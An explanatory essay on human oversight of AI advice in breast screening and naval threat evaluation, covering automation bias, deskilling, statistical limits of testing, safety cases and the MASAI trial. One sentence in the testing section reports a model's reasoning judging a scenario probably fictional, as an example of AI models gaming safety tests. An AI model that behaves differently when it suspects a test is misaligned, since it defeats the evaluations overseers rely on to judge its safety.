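Suppose a programme considers one missed cancer as bad as 800 extra readings. The software should then clear a woman by itself only if her chance of cancer is below 1 in 800, or 0.125%. At a stated risk of 0.1%, the expected harm of clearing her is equivalent to 0.001 × 800 = 0.8 readings. This is less than the one reading saved, so the software clears her. But the true risk in that row of the table is 0.2%, which raises the expected harm to 1.6 readings, so all 8,000 women should have gone to a radiologist. A calibration error of 0.1 percentage points would reverse the decision for most of the women screened.

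Radiologists also make mistakes. If the reviewer corrects only a share h of the machine's errors, the cost of review becomes R + (1 − h) × p × E. The rule changes to

p > R ÷ (h × E).

If h is one half, the threshold doubles to 0.25%, because each review achieves half as much. Reviewers may also recall healthy women, and the programme should include this harm in R.

On a warship, the main drawback of review is delay. If a check takes 15 seconds and the crew has four minutes, the delay does almost no harm. With 40 seconds left, the same check could lose the ship one of its two chances to intercept a missile. The rule then favours the machine more often, even though a wrong decision to fire is irreversible. Nobody has good data for these probabilities, and a commander still has a duty to verify a target even when the calculation favours the machine. A navy that finds the result unacceptable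 has to restrict automatic firing in advance, for instance by ruling it out near airline routes.

Users differ over how they want to see uncertainty. Some of the people Health Education England interviewed always valued extra information, while others wanted a firm recommendation, or none at all if the system was too uncertain. The second group's preference makes sense for someone under time pressure. But if a system visibly withholds recommendations in difficult cases, users may think its remaining answers are safer than they are.

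### Wrong advice on mammograms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by showing 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, on which higher categories mostly mean greater suspicion of cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

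| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are large, but they don't show how many mistakes the advice caused. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare the results with unaided reading, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so some of the differences may come from correct suggestions helping people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, adds that the figures cannot simply be applied to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

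In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases with AI (0.44 compared with 0.47). All the readers used AI in the second round, so the order could have had some effect, but it is unlikely to explain a fall in sensitivity of this size.

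False alarms had the opposite effect. For 14 healthy women whose images the software had marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked her images without AI, but only two did so when the software displayed marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured the readers, in which case a mark's score can influence them more than the mark itself.

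False alarms from AI may sway inexperienced scan readers more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for weak, bulging arteries, with and without AI. When the software raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

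Advice can still help on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were better at distinguishing the women with cancer from those without it when they used AI. The Radiological Society of North America reports no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time.

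The net effect of the advice depends on how often the software is wrong. In the example at the start, it missed 12 of 80 cancers. If readers found 71% of those 12 unaided and 39% with AI, they would miss about four more cancers with the advice. To make up for this, the software would have to raise detection among the other 68 by about 6 percentage points. A good product might do that, and its average results would then not show the extra misses.

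The same figures affect the abstention rule. Of the 8,000 women with the lowest scores, 16 had cancer. Reviewing all their scans would take 8,000 readings. If radiologists found 71% of these cancers, as they did without seeing the software's reassurance, they would find about 11, worth roughly 9,100 readings on the programme's scale. If they found 39%, as they did when they saw it, they would find about six, worth 5,000. Human review would therefore be worthwhile only if the reviewer did not see the reassurance. Real screening would give different numbers, since the test set contained unusually many errors, but the harm from showing the score could be just as important.

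### Working with unexplained marks

Experiments with prepared cases can't show how colleagues come to understand a tool. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on earlier observations of British radiologists using a prototype that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The designers intended the prototype to replace the first of two readers, but it gave no reasons for its marks.

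The radiologists supplied their own reasons for the software's marks. One dismissed a row of marks as lying on "innocent things". Another recognised a mark near the edge of the film as an artefact because they had seen the software do this before. Over time they built up what Procter and colleagues call a "biography" of the system. This is a kind of calibrated trust, but it was based on remembered cases rather than knowledge of how the software worked, so it was probably incomplete and partly wrong.

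The prototype also created work for the second reader. A human first reader writes a report for a colleague with the same training and includes only what matters. The software gave all its marks the same status, so the second reader had to explain away each irrelevant one. The system showed no improvement in real-world settings, and no screening programme adopted it.

The software raised many false alarms, and a modern system would need less correction. Procter and colleagues think radiologists would still need reasons for its advice, because they have to justify their own decisions to colleagues and patients. Radiologists do seem to have that duty, but a report of the software's error rate in similar cases might satisfy it better than a heat map. A simple improvement would be to let radiologists record and share what they notice about the software, so that new colleagues don't have to start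 from nothing.

### Loss of skill

People who use AI regularly may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI.

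The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed, for instance in the proportion of women. Zhou notes that the study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

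A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured skill by counting the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

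| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only clear change was the temporary improvement among inexperienced doctors. The trial could have missed a modest loss because some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. Some individual doctors' results improved, while others' got worse.

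The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. This would reassure a hospital that abandons a product, but it is less reassuring for a warship whose software fails during an attack. The crew would have to switch to unaided work immediately, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation. The ship's training plan should therefore include regular practice without the software and tests of how well the crew performs.

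AI might also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better. The study included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily have produced the result.

### Attempts to reduce the errors

Changes to the display have had some success in reducing how often people follow wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps. The researchers had secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. When the advice appeared first, readers followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases without heat maps and 32 of 180 with them.

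This is surprising because heat maps explain individual results poorly. They may have worked by prompting a second look. But everyone saw the heat maps last, after reading the same images twice, and half the women had cancer. If the maps still reflected the software's original output, they may also have conflicted with the altered advice, which would not happen with a genuine error. The effect was also smaller after adjustment for other factors.

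Pesapane advises radiologists to form an opinion before opening the AI's output, but the experiment gives this limited support. When radiologists saw the ordinary advice after an initial reading, they still changed a correct answer towards a wrong one in 61 of 180 cases, almost as often as they followed wrong advice that appeared first. The two rates measure slightly different things, but forming an opinion first evidently protected them less than one might hope. Recording that opinion would at least show investigators which radiologists had changed their minds, and why.

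In some other tasks, making people think before they see advice has reduced overreliance more than simple explanations have. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found this in 2021 on a nutrition task, using designs that made users wait for the advice, ask for it or decide for themselves first. Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a manufacturer guided by satisfaction surveys would tend to remove them.

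Taib and colleagues recommend setting thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. This has a limit, because reviewing more marks takes more time. According to AuntMinnie, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

There is less evidence for training. RSNA reports that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These are proposals rather than results. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested training about automation bias in a simulated flying task. The training reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems because the system had failed to flag them. Missing a cancer that the system gave a reassuring score is a mistake of the second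 kind.

General knowledge of AI may not be enough in defence either. In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. This bias levelled off as knowledge increased further. The participants were members of the public, so trained crews may behave differently. British defence rules require operators to understand a system's behaviour and limits, according to *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*. A short introductory course may not give them that understanding.

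A different division of work avoids some of the problem by keeping the software's judgment separate from the person's. Suppose the software and a radiologist each miss 20% of cancers, independently of each other. Only 4% of cancers would then be missed by both. If the radiologist sees the software's all-clear and adopts it half the time, that share rises to 12%. In practice, the same cancers tend to be difficult for both, so the benefit of a second opinion is smaller than this.

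*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* found a similar pattern when it simulated five ways of organising screening. Automation bias worsened results when several readers were involved but improved them when there was only one, presumably because following accurate advice helps a reader who has no colleague to consult. A programme with double reading therefore has good reason to hide the software's score until the radiologist has recorded a decision. Doing so requires a third reader for the disagreements, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that retrospective simulations may underestimate this extra work.

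Adding a second person who sees the same advice may not help much. In the flying experiment, two-person crews made as many such errors as people working alone. On a warship, one operator could instead check transponder replies and airline routes without seeing the software's ranking. Trials with crews would be needed to find out whether the operator can finish these checks in time.

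## How much testing a safety claim needs

Suppose a navy requires that its threat evaluation software rank no more than 1 airliner track in 10,000 as the most urgent threat. In trials, the software handles 10,000 airliner tracks without making this mistake. That is encouraging, but software that makes the mistake once in 10,000 tracks on average would still have a 37% chance of the same result. The navy needs to know how many more tests would be enough, and whether the tests resemble what the ship will meet at sea.

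### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of failure on each test. If the tests are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chance of failure in the next, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the team needs enough tests that software failing at rate p would get through them all only 5% of the time:

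(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 tests, or about 30,000.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe because they have never seen it go badly wrong. After 100 operations without a particular complication, the complication's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

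The table shows how quickly the numbers grow, assuming that a ship's radar picks up 300 different airliners a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure | Time to record them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 27 years |

A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 tests to support the 1 in 10,000 claim, and a plan that allows two needs about 63,000. The team has to choose the plan before testing starts, because otherwise it could keep testing until the figures happened to look good.

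The chance that software is good enough after passing a test depends partly on what people knew about it beforehand, so a pass doesn't mean that the chance is 95%. If every product a company submitted failed once in 10,000 cases, about one in 20 would still pass. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating prior knowledge openly and including it in the calculation, because deliberately cautious limits can mislead people who use them in later decisions.

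### Tests that do not count

A radar may update one airliner's track several hundred times, so 30,000 updates could come from only 100 flights. If the software's mistakes depend on something about the flight, such as a faulty transponder, the navy has run only 100 independent tests. It can then rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 33, not 1 in 10,000. The four X-ray images from one woman's screening are not four independent tests either. Running the software again on the same image adds nothing if it always gives the same answer.

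Tests run before a system is changed may not count as evidence of its safety afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an attempt to correct one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the result could be. The problem is greater for a trained model, because retraining can alter its answer to every image. Developers also need new test cases after retraining, because correcting the model until it passes the old ones in effect trains it on the test.

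The test cases must also resemble those that arise in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a failure rate applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a rate for another environment. Testing a ship's system on thirty thousand airliners cruising over the Atlantic shows little about how it will perform near a busy airport, where aircraft climb, descend and turn.

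Simulation can supply millions of cases but leave out whatever would have caused the failure. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the equipment that runs the tests and the method for deciding whether each answer was right. That method can be a weak point in medicine too. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of retinal images in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

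General-purpose models are also harder to test because a model may behave differently in real use than in a scenario it identifies as a likely test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro described a scenario as probably fictional.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even if one system on an airliner just met this standard, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the standard would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

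Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Anyone confident that the system will run for another million hours without failing must have been confident before the test began.

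Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that by the 40th failure of a command and control system, the total testing time was about 22 times the average time between failures that the software had then reached. By the 130th failure, it was about 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

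They then consider what else could justify such confidence:

- A good development process helps, but if a company's last ten products all met the standard, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance that the next one will at 11 in 12.
- Two programs written by separate teams are safer than one, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as radiologists and software miss some of the same cancers.
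- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining these with testing supports a stronger claim, though Littlewood and Strigini expected it to fall several orders of magnitude short of what some applications need. They concluded that a buyer should do without such a system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less demanding requirement.

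Some engineers object to using probabilities for design faults, which they think wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Others have cited Littlewood and Strigini to defend certifying software by how its developers worked, arguing that nobody can measure its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a disagreement about which working methods are safer is a disagreement about how often accidents will happen. They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Their reply is convincing, but the missing evidence is still just as hard to collect.

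Machine learning usually falls short well before this limit matters. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares trained models with the strictest level in a common industrial safety standard. That level allows between 1 failure in 100,000 demands and 1 in 10,000, while models for common classification tasks typically get between 1 case in 1,000 and 1 in 10 wrong. A few hundred tests are often enough to expose such an error rate.

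Screening software can still be useful at such rates, because radiologists also miss cancers. A ship's software is harder to justify on test results alone, so the navy might accept a higher error rate from the model and add a separate check. If the model wrongly ranks 1 airliner in 1,000 as the top threat, and an officer with independent information catches nine of every ten such errors, 1 airliner in 10,000 is still wrongly treated as the top threat. That figure will be higher if the officer tends to misjudge the same aircraft as the model.

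### How a good test result produces mostly false alarms

Even if the tests are sound, most alarms can be false when the danger is rare, as in the earlier screening example. The table gives illustrative figures for both systems.

| | Breast screening | Air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 100,000 women | 1,000,000 tracks |
| Dangerous cases | 600 cancers (6 in 1,000) | 100 hostile tracks (1 in 10,000) |
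| True alarms | 480 (80% sensitivity) | 99 (99% sensitivity) |
| Harmless cases | 99,400 | 999,900 |
| False alarms | 1,491 (98.5% specificity) | 1,000 (99.9% specificity) |
| Share of alarms that are true | 480 of 1,971, or 24% | 99 of 1,099, or 9% |

The air defence software is better on both measures, yet a smaller share of its alarms are true. For half of its alarms to be true, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the navy would have to test it on about 30,000 independent harmless tracks without a false alarm to show that the rate was that low.

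Developers can hide this problem unintentionally. Because cancers are rare, they often test on a collection in which half the women have cancer. In that collection, 98% of the same screening software's alarms would be true. Such a collection is good for measuring sensitivity, but working out how likely an alarm is to be true in a clinic requires recalculating with the clinic's cancer rate.

### Judging a system by its worst critical case

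An average can also hide a group of cases in which the system is dangerous. Suppose the navy tests its software on 100,000 independent airliner tracks, and the software ranks four of them as the top threat.

| | Tracks | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an airline route or answering the transponder signal | 99,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Off the route and not answering | 200 | 4 | 1 in 50 |
| All airliners | 100,000 | 4 | 1 in 25,000 |

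The software meets the required error rate of 1 in 10,000, even after allowing for chance. But all its errors involve the aircraft an officer would most want advice about, and it gets 1 in 50 of these wrong.

The remedy is to list the critical cases before testing, set a limit for each, and reject the system if it fails in any of them. The limits should reflect how much harm each error could do. Hawkins and colleagues note that a car misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far more dangerous than one misreading it as 30. They suggest looking for critical cases in differences between patients, in the surroundings and sensors, and in known weaknesses of the technology. They also describe a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. A good overall result on such data would be little evidence that the model works for women.

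Testing each critical case separately requires many more tests. Five critical cases, each with a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000, need 3,000 tests apiece without a failure, or 15,000 in all. Breast screening provides few cancers to test on. If software finds 24 of 30 cancers in very dense breasts, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be from 63% to 90%. If it finds 240 of 300, the range narrows to between 75% and 84%. But if 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and a tenth of the cancers are in very dense breasts, developers need data from half a million screened women to get 300 such cancers, so they would have to collect past cases from many hospitals.

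Judging a system by its worst group can also lead to rejecting a good one by chance. Suppose software finds 80% of cancers in every group, and the developers test it on 20 groups with 30 cancers each. There is about a 70% chance that it will find two-thirds or fewer of the cancers in at least one group. The list of groups should therefore be short, and the hazard analysis should determine which groups are on it.

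### The safety case

A safety case combines the tests with everything else that bears on safety. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The fragment below covers the airliners that had caused the errors, after the developers retrained the software and the navy tested it on new cases.

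| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The software ranks an off-route airliner that isn't answering as the top threat in fewer than 1 case in 1,000 |
| Argument | Software with a higher failure rate would very probably have failed at least once in 3,000 independent and representative tests |
| Evidence | A report of 3,000 tests without a failure, each using a different flight; a record showing that the ship carries the version tested |
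| Doubt | Only 400 of the flights were real, and the simulator may make turns smoother than pilots do |

Unless someone can show that the simulator is realistic, the 400 real flights support a limit of only about 1 in 133. The navy could compare simulated turns with real ones, record more flights, weaken the claim or add another safeguard. A summary reading "3,000 tests, no failures" would have given it no reason to do any of these.

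A full safety case contains many such fragments, and each can depend on others. In an example from Adler and Klaes, an infrared camera protects factory workers by detecting their body heat. The supplier's argument depends on the heat reaching the camera, so the factory may have to restrict what workers wear.

Separate reviews can miss connections between safety and security. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of them from the US Defense Department, describe security testers who look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot even though a misleading pattern placed in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. Kapusta and colleagues want one argument that covers safety, security, law and performance and is kept up to date for as long as the system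 is in use.

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, adapts the safety case to machine learning in six stages. For a screening tool, they would work roughly as follows:

1. Define what the model contributes to safety, including how closely a clinician checks its output.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements, such as rates of true and false alarms.
3. Specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, for example with images from the X-ray machines that British hospitals use.
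4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it on a separate set of data.
6. Install it in the wider system and test the two together.

Each stage adds part of the argument, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the tool misses too many cancers in dense breasts at stage 5, the team may have to collect more images or reconsider the requirement.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. The process requires 34 items of evidence for one component. The example shows that a team can complete the process, but not that the result is safer on the road than a product developed without it. AMLAS also takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. If a navy has accepted too high a risk to airliners, even a flawless AMLAS argument will show only that the model meets a requirement that allows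 too much risk.

### The Nimrod safety case

In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, probably after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. Its recent safety case should have identified this danger. *The Nimrod Review*, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

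Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recounts what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. The ministry had left the work to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part, and very few knew the document existed. About 40% of the risks remained open or without adequate safeguards, including the fatal one, and the document didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system beside the hot pipe. Many of those involved assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe anyway.

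Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They were written to argue that the equipment was safe, rather than to find out why it might not be. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound. He calls this "paper safety". Diagrams can make it worse, and he had seen some that were yards long. An AMLAS case could fail in the same way if a supplier produced all 34 items and nobody on the ship read them.

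He nevertheless considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them within the armed forces and giving front-line staff a major role. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, and its guidance still treats the safety case as best practice.

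Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that her paper gives too much weight to the Nimrod accident and doesn't establish that safety cases fail, and cited published data from the North Sea oil and gas industry against one of its statements. This is a fair answer to an argument from one accident, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence about how well safety cases work as a regulatory tool. Giving someone outside the project the job of looking for reasons to doubt the system's safety, and enough authority to delay its release, can partly address Leveson's concern.

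The Nimrod case is also relevant to whether safety has to come first. Work on the safety case began in 2001, for an aircraft dating from the 1960s. Haddon-Cave agrees with two York specialists, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that reconstructing the safety case an old system should have had is counterproductive, and that looking for its present hazards is better. But his review called the late safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The fuel and the hot pipe were still close together, and a competent team could have found that hazard.

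## Evidence from breast cancer screening

In 1998, the FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms, known as computer-aided detection, after promising results on selected sets of images. American clinics kept their existing routine, in which usually one radiologist read the images, and the software added marks for the radiologist to accept or dismiss. Uptake was slow until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, increased its payment for mammograms read with the software. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

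### Computer-aided detection in routine use

In 2007 Fenton and colleagues reported on 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven clinics had adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but they found cancer at almost the same rate as before (4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15). Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could easily have been chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found.

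These early results came mostly from film mammograms and from radiologists who were new to the software. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, therefore looked at 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup analysis. By then the software was costing over $400 million a year.

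The laboratory studies measured whether the software could mark a cancer, but not whether a radiologist would act on the mark. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate, the software would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of false marks can easily dismiss the mark on a real cancer too. Radiologists also overlooked visible cancers more often when the software had not marked them, a form of automation bias.

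*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a British trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women to test whether one reader with similar software could match two readers without it. The single reader found 87.2% of cancers and the two readers found 87.7%, though the single reader recalled slightly more women. The software may therefore have been more useful for saving a second reader's time than as an addition to one reader's work. But the trial did not include a single reader working without the software, so it can't show how much the software contributed.

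### How the MASAI trial worked

Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the Swedish trial known as MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Before the trial began, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had tried a risk score from 1 to 10 on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancers (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). MASAI used the same kind of score to decide how many radiologists should read each woman's images.

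A commercial product, Transpara version 1.7, scored every examination in the AI group. One radiologist read the images if the score was between 1 and 9, and two read them if it was 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The threshold determines most of the saving. Double reading of 100 women takes 200 readings. If ten of them score 10 and only those ten are read twice, the total is 90 + (2 × 10) = 110 readings, or 45% fewer. The reduction in the trial was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

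It also determines which cancers are read by only one radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian data. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so about one in eight would have gone to a single radiologist. Version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. A programme that installs the newer version will therefore divide the work somewhat differently than MASAI did, even if it keeps the same threshold.

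Most women in the AI group had only one reader, so the researchers planned an early safety analysis to check that detection had not fallen. It covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 6.1 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In the full trial, detection was 29% higher with AI.

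### The final results

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not show that fewer were missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in the *Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women and followed them for two years.

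The table combines these results with the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The numbers of cancers found at screening follow from the sensitivities.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
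| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18.

AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* is typical of the press coverage. The 12% comes from the ratio of 0.88, but the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. There were 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women with standard reading. The trial's results are compatible with anything from 114 to 208 under the AI arrangement, or from 35% fewer to 18% more.

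The 12% reduction is a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women. If the two arrangements were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12% from this starting rate. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction non-significant but still supports AI in screening.

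Non-inferiority is still a useful result, because the AI group needed far fewer readings. Whether it is good enough depends on the margin, which at 20% allowed for up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The largest increase consistent with the data was only slightly smaller. A programme with plenty of radiologists might want stronger evidence before giving up second readings, but one that is delaying appointments for lack of radiologists could reasonably accept this result.

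Gommers and colleagues also report that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), larger (38 compared with 48) or of a typically more aggressive subtype (43 compared with 59). They present these comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are small, so the differences are better treated as a reason for further study than as an established benefit.

The improvement in sensitivity is statistically stronger (p = 0.031) and was consistent across ages and breast densities, which is reassuring for women with dense breasts. But sensitivity can rise because the software helps radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, or because it helps them find cancers that would have caused no symptoms in that time. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds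 of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

### PRAIM and the problem of choice

The German PRAIM study was much larger and closer to ordinary practice, but its design was weaker. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI software from the German company Vara.

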